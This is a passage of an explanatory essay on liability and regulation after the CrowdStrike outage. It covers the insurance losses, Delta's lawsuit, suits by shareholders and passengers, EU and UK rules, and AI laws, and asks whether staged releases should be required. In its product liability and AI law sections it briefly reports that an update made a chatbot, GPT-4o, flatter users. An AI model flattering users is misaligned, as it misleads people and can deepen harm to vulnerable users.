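Large customers can buy insurance, but they still bear much of the loss. United Airlines puts its covered losses from the CrowdStrike outage at $113.7 million, of which it had to bear the first $50 million (44%) itself. According to Insurance Business' *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim* (2026), seven insurers paid their full limits and United sued an eighth, Homesite, over a further $5 million. The dispute concerns the meals, hotels and refunds that United gave stranded passengers. Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says* reports Homesite's reply that third parties had already fully compensated the airline.

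CrowdStrike's own costs have been small by comparison. *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note in its annual accounts, records about $178 million in outage expenses up to January 2026, after insurance. CrowdStrike added $18 million in the following three months. The total of about $196 million is less than 4% of the losses that Parametrix estimated for the Fortune 500 alone. It excludes lost sales and the concessions CrowdStrike gave customers to keep them. CrowdStrike's settlement offers to customers were too small to matter to its accounts, and insurance covers them entirely.

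Customers did not leave in large numbers either. In August 2026, CrowdStrike (2026) reported a record quarterly increase of $333 million in annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its subscriptions.

### Delta's lawsuit

Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights and says the outage cost it more than $500 million. In October 2024, it sued CrowdStrike in Georgia on claims including breach of contract, gross negligence, computer trespass and fraud (Delta Air Lines, 2024).

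Delta's contract with CrowdStrike limits damages and excludes indirect losses, so Delta needed a legal theory that avoided those limits. Ordinary negligence would probably not work, because Georgia's economic loss rule generally stops a business from using negligence law to recover money lost through a failed contract. Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe was unpersuaded by Delta's general arguments against the rule, according to Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta's $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike*. She described the companies as "successful, sophisticated business entities" that could have written their contract differently.

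In May 2025 Ellerbe nevertheless let two important claims proceed:

- **Gross negligence**, a much more serious lack of care than an ordinary mistake. Delta alleged that CrowdStrike released the update with hardly any testing and "without staged deployments", as CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* reports.
- **Computer trespass**, meaning access to a computer without permission. Delta said it had chosen not to receive automatic updates and that CrowdStrike changed its machines anyway.

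KSL's *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* reports that a narrower fraud claim also survived, about an alleged promise not to put an "unauthorized back door" into Delta's computers. The judge dismissed Delta's fraud claims about statements made before the 2022 contract. Delta had already dropped its product liability claim.

Ellerbe's decision to let the gross negligence claim proceed is the closest a court has come to treating an unstaged release as a legal wrong. But Ellerbe decided only that the allegations, if true, could support a claim, and Georgia judges dismiss a case at that stage only if no possible evidence could support it.

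The trespass claim could affect more vendors. CrowdStrike let customers delay new sensor code but sent detection content to everyone. If Delta wins this claim, vendors that offer customers a choice about updates will have to make clear which updates the choice covers, or apply it to all of them.

CrowdStrike's lawyer expects the contract to cap any damages in the single-digit millions, and Transportation Today interprets the ruling as supporting that view. But the court has not decided the amount, and Georgia courts often refuse to enforce liability limits in cases of gross negligence. CrowdStrike and Microsoft also say Delta recovered slowly because its systems were outdated and it refused help. American and United were almost back to normal within three days, while Delta took five. In June 2026 the two sides were still collecting evidence from each other.

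### Shareholders and passengers

Shareholders sued CrowdStrike within two weeks of the outage, claiming that its executives had misled them about how it tested software. Judge Robert Pitman dismissed the case in January 2026. He found that the investors had adequately alleged only two false or misleading statements and had not shown a strong likelihood of intent or severe recklessness, according to Mondaq's *Western District of Texas Dismisses Putative Securities Class Action Against Cybersecurity Company*. Their allegation that the company's culture put speed first to maximise profits was not enough, as Bloomberg Government's *CrowdStrike Beats Investor Suit Over Massive Software Outage* (2026) reports. The investors did not appeal. By the end of April, courts had also dismissed the remaining suits shareholders had brought against executives on the company's behalf.

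Passengers instead lost because of a 1978 federal law that deregulated the airlines and stops states from enforcing rules related to airline prices, routes or services. In *Del Rio v. CrowdStrike* (2025), Judge Pitman of the US District Court for the Western District of Texas held that this law barred passengers' state-law claims against an airline's software supplier as well as the airline. The US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit affirmed the dismissal in May without giving reasons (*Del Rio v. CrowdStrike*, 2026).

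Pitman expected that vendors liable for flight disruptions would change their practices for airlines and charge them more. Supporters of liability want the change in practices and accept the higher charges that come with it. Pitman treated both effects as reasons why the claims could not proceed, because Congress had left airline services to the market.

### Europe's new product liability law

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and the developers of AI systems as manufacturers. A claimant has to prove that a defect in the product caused damage, but not that the company was careless. Companies may have to disclose evidence, and courts can sometimes presume a defect (Law360, *EU Product Liability Directive 2024/2853*, 2025).

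The old law, from 1985, let a manufacturer escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. This made sense for products like kettles, but a faulty update can break a program years after its sale. Article 11 of the new directive removes this defence for defects due to "software, including software updates or upgrades", if these are within the manufacturer's control. The directive also removes the defence for "a lack of software updates or upgrades necessary to maintain safety", so a company that delays an urgent repair can be liable too.

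Under this law, a manufacturer keeps control of a product as long as it "has the ability to supply software updates or upgrades", which is true of the makers of almost every program that updates itself. IBF Solutions, a product safety consultancy, concludes that a manufacturer with continuing control cannot defend itself by showing that the defect appeared later. Product Law Perspective (2026) applies these exceptions to another defence, that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge of the time, but Article 11 applies them to defects that arise later. Product Law Perspective also points out that companies cannot limit this liability by contract, so a "fees paid" clause would not protect them.

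The directive would still have done little for most victims of the CrowdStrike outage. Only individuals can claim, and only for death or injury, damage to property not used purely for business, or the loss of personal data. Delta could not claim for its cancelled flights, nor a bank for its lost revenue. A patient might have a claim if they could show that the failure of a hospital's computers caused their injury.

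The provision that may matter most for AI counts "medically recognised damage to psychological health" as injury. Someone whose delusions worsened after an update made a chatbot more flattering could try to claim under it. But the directive's introduction excludes information from the definition of a product, so courts will have to decide whether a chatbot's harmful answer is information or the behaviour of defective software.

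American courts have begun to consider the same question. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a product liability claim proceed against Character Technologies, a chatbot company, over the death of a 14-year-old user. The parties later agreed to settle, so the court issued no final ruling.

### Rules for security and finance

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for software and connected devices. Most apply from December 2027, although manufacturers have had to report exploited flaws and severe security incidents since September 2026. The act encourages automatic updates and requires manufacturers to release security fixes "without delay". It does not require a canary release. A company could probably defend a ten-minute first stage as prompt, but a week-long rollout would be harder to defend while attackers were using the flaw.

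Finance has more detailed rules. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks and insurers to make sure changes to their systems are "recorded, tested, assessed, approved, implemented and verified in a controlled manner". A bank can do this for its own changes but has little control over updates pushed by a supplier.

DORA therefore also gives European regulators some power over suppliers they designate as critical. The first list, published in November 2025, had 19 suppliers, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, but not CrowdStrike, Cloudflare, OpenAI or Anthropic. Regulators can inspect a designated supplier and make recommendations about "the roll-out of patches, updates, encryption and other security measures". They could use this power to recommend staged release specifically.

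The supplier has 60 days to accept a recommendation or explain why it refuses. Regulators can fine it for withholding information but not for rejecting their advice. Their last resort is to have national authorities tell banks to stop using the service. That would be a drastic step against a cloud company that hundreds of banks depend on, so suppliers may not take the threat very seriously.

Britain's rules for critical third parties, in force since January 2025, bind suppliers more directly. A designated supplier must assess the risks of each change to its important services, test the change beforehand and make it in a way that limits the chance of an incident. Staged release would be an obvious way to comply. But the rules apply only to companies the Treasury has designated, and a year after they took effect it had designated none. A parliamentary committee criticised the delay.

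### What AI laws require

The heaviest duties in the EU's AI Act apply to uses classed as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, and have yet to take effect. When they do, a provider that substantially modifies a high-risk system will have to repeat the assessment the system passed before sale. A general chatbot usually isn't classed as high-risk.

Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had separate duties to assess and reduce "systemic risks" and to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, explains how to meet these duties. Its safety chapter concentrates on four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control over AI, cyberattacks, and large-scale manipulation.

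Under the code, a company has to update its risk report if further training or new tools undermine its earlier reasons for considering a released model safe. If the change is deliberate, the company has to finish the new assessment before release. The code also lists "staging the access to the model" as a possible safeguard, for example by expanding access gradually based on monitoring, but a company may choose other safeguards.

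California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power to publish a report when they release a new model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The law leaves each large developer to explain how it decides when a modification is substantial. It doesn't require staged release.

SB 53 is about catastrophic risk, which it defines as a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in property damage, from causes such as weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. Neither SB 53 nor the code was written for ordinary behavioural faults.

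| Fault or change | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| New training gives a released model dangerous biological skills | New risk assessment before release | New public report if the developer considers the change substantial |
| A model helps carry out an attack that kills 60 people | Incident report within days | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
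| An update makes a chatbot flatter users, as GPT-4o did | Probably nothing, unless it leads to death or serious harm to health | Nothing |
| Server bugs make answers worse for weeks, as at Anthropic | Nothing | Nothing |

The last two rows describe real failures that affected many people, and in both cases the companies voluntarily published detailed accounts. Under these laws, a company could usually say nothing about a similar fault.

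### Should the law require staged releases?

Supporters of stronger rules argue that vendors spend too little on safe releases because their customers bear most of the loss. In an earlier example, a one-hour canary stage saved an expected $0.57 per machine. A vendor that bears 4% of the damage would save about two cents of that. If the stage cost the vendor five cents per machine, it would skip the stage, even though its customers would gain far more than five cents.

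Customers also bear the losses from delay, but the two distortions probably don't cancel out, because buyers can judge detection speed more easily than release procedures. CrowdStrike's restrictive contract, low costs and record sales fit this argument.

Some companies have improved how they release updates without being forced to, which is evidence against the need for rules. CrowdStrike was releasing content updates in stages within three weeks of its outage, long before any court had ruled against it. Cloudflare and Microsoft also rebuilt their release systems after outages. But all three made these changes only after a major failure, and a rule is most useful if it is in place before the first one.

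Opponents fear that requiring staged releases would slow security fixes. This is a serious objection to fixed waiting periods, since attackers now often strike before a patch comes out. It is a weaker objection to a rule that allows a very short first stage in an emergency. There is no direct evidence either way, because no government has yet required software vendors in general to release updates in stages.

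They also argue that such rules favour large firms. A small vendor has too few users to form a useful canary group, and it must spread the cost of compliance over fewer sales. Europe's privacy law, the GDPR, offers a rough comparison. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that soon after it took effect in 2018, websites used 15% fewer outside technology vendors, and the market for those vendors became 17% more concentrated. The GDPR covers much more than software releases, so the effect of a staging rule could be far smaller, especially if it exempted vendors with few users.

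A less common objection to a staging rule is that a company can comply without making its releases much safer. Azure Front Door's fault of October 2025 appeared only after the last stage, and the users in OpenAI's trial liked the flattering model, so a regulator who only counted stages would have approved both releases.

It therefore seems better to regulate how providers decide to release a change than to set how many stages or hours a release must take. Rules could require a large provider to release changes in stages by default, write down in advance which results would stop a release, and record its reasons whenever it sent a change to everyone at once. After a serious failure, a regulator or court could compare that record with what happened. An AI provider would also have to record which behavioural faults it had tested for, since a general promise to monitor quality would not have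 shown that nobody was measuring flattery.

Liability could supplement such a rule, but making vendors pay for every loss would go too far. Delta's slow recovery suggests that customers can also reduce the damage, and a customer sure of full compensation would have less reason to keep a backup. The law could instead let contracts cap damages for ordinary mistakes but not for gross negligence. A vendor that sent an untested change to millions of machines at once, without an emergency, would then risk paying much more than a refund.
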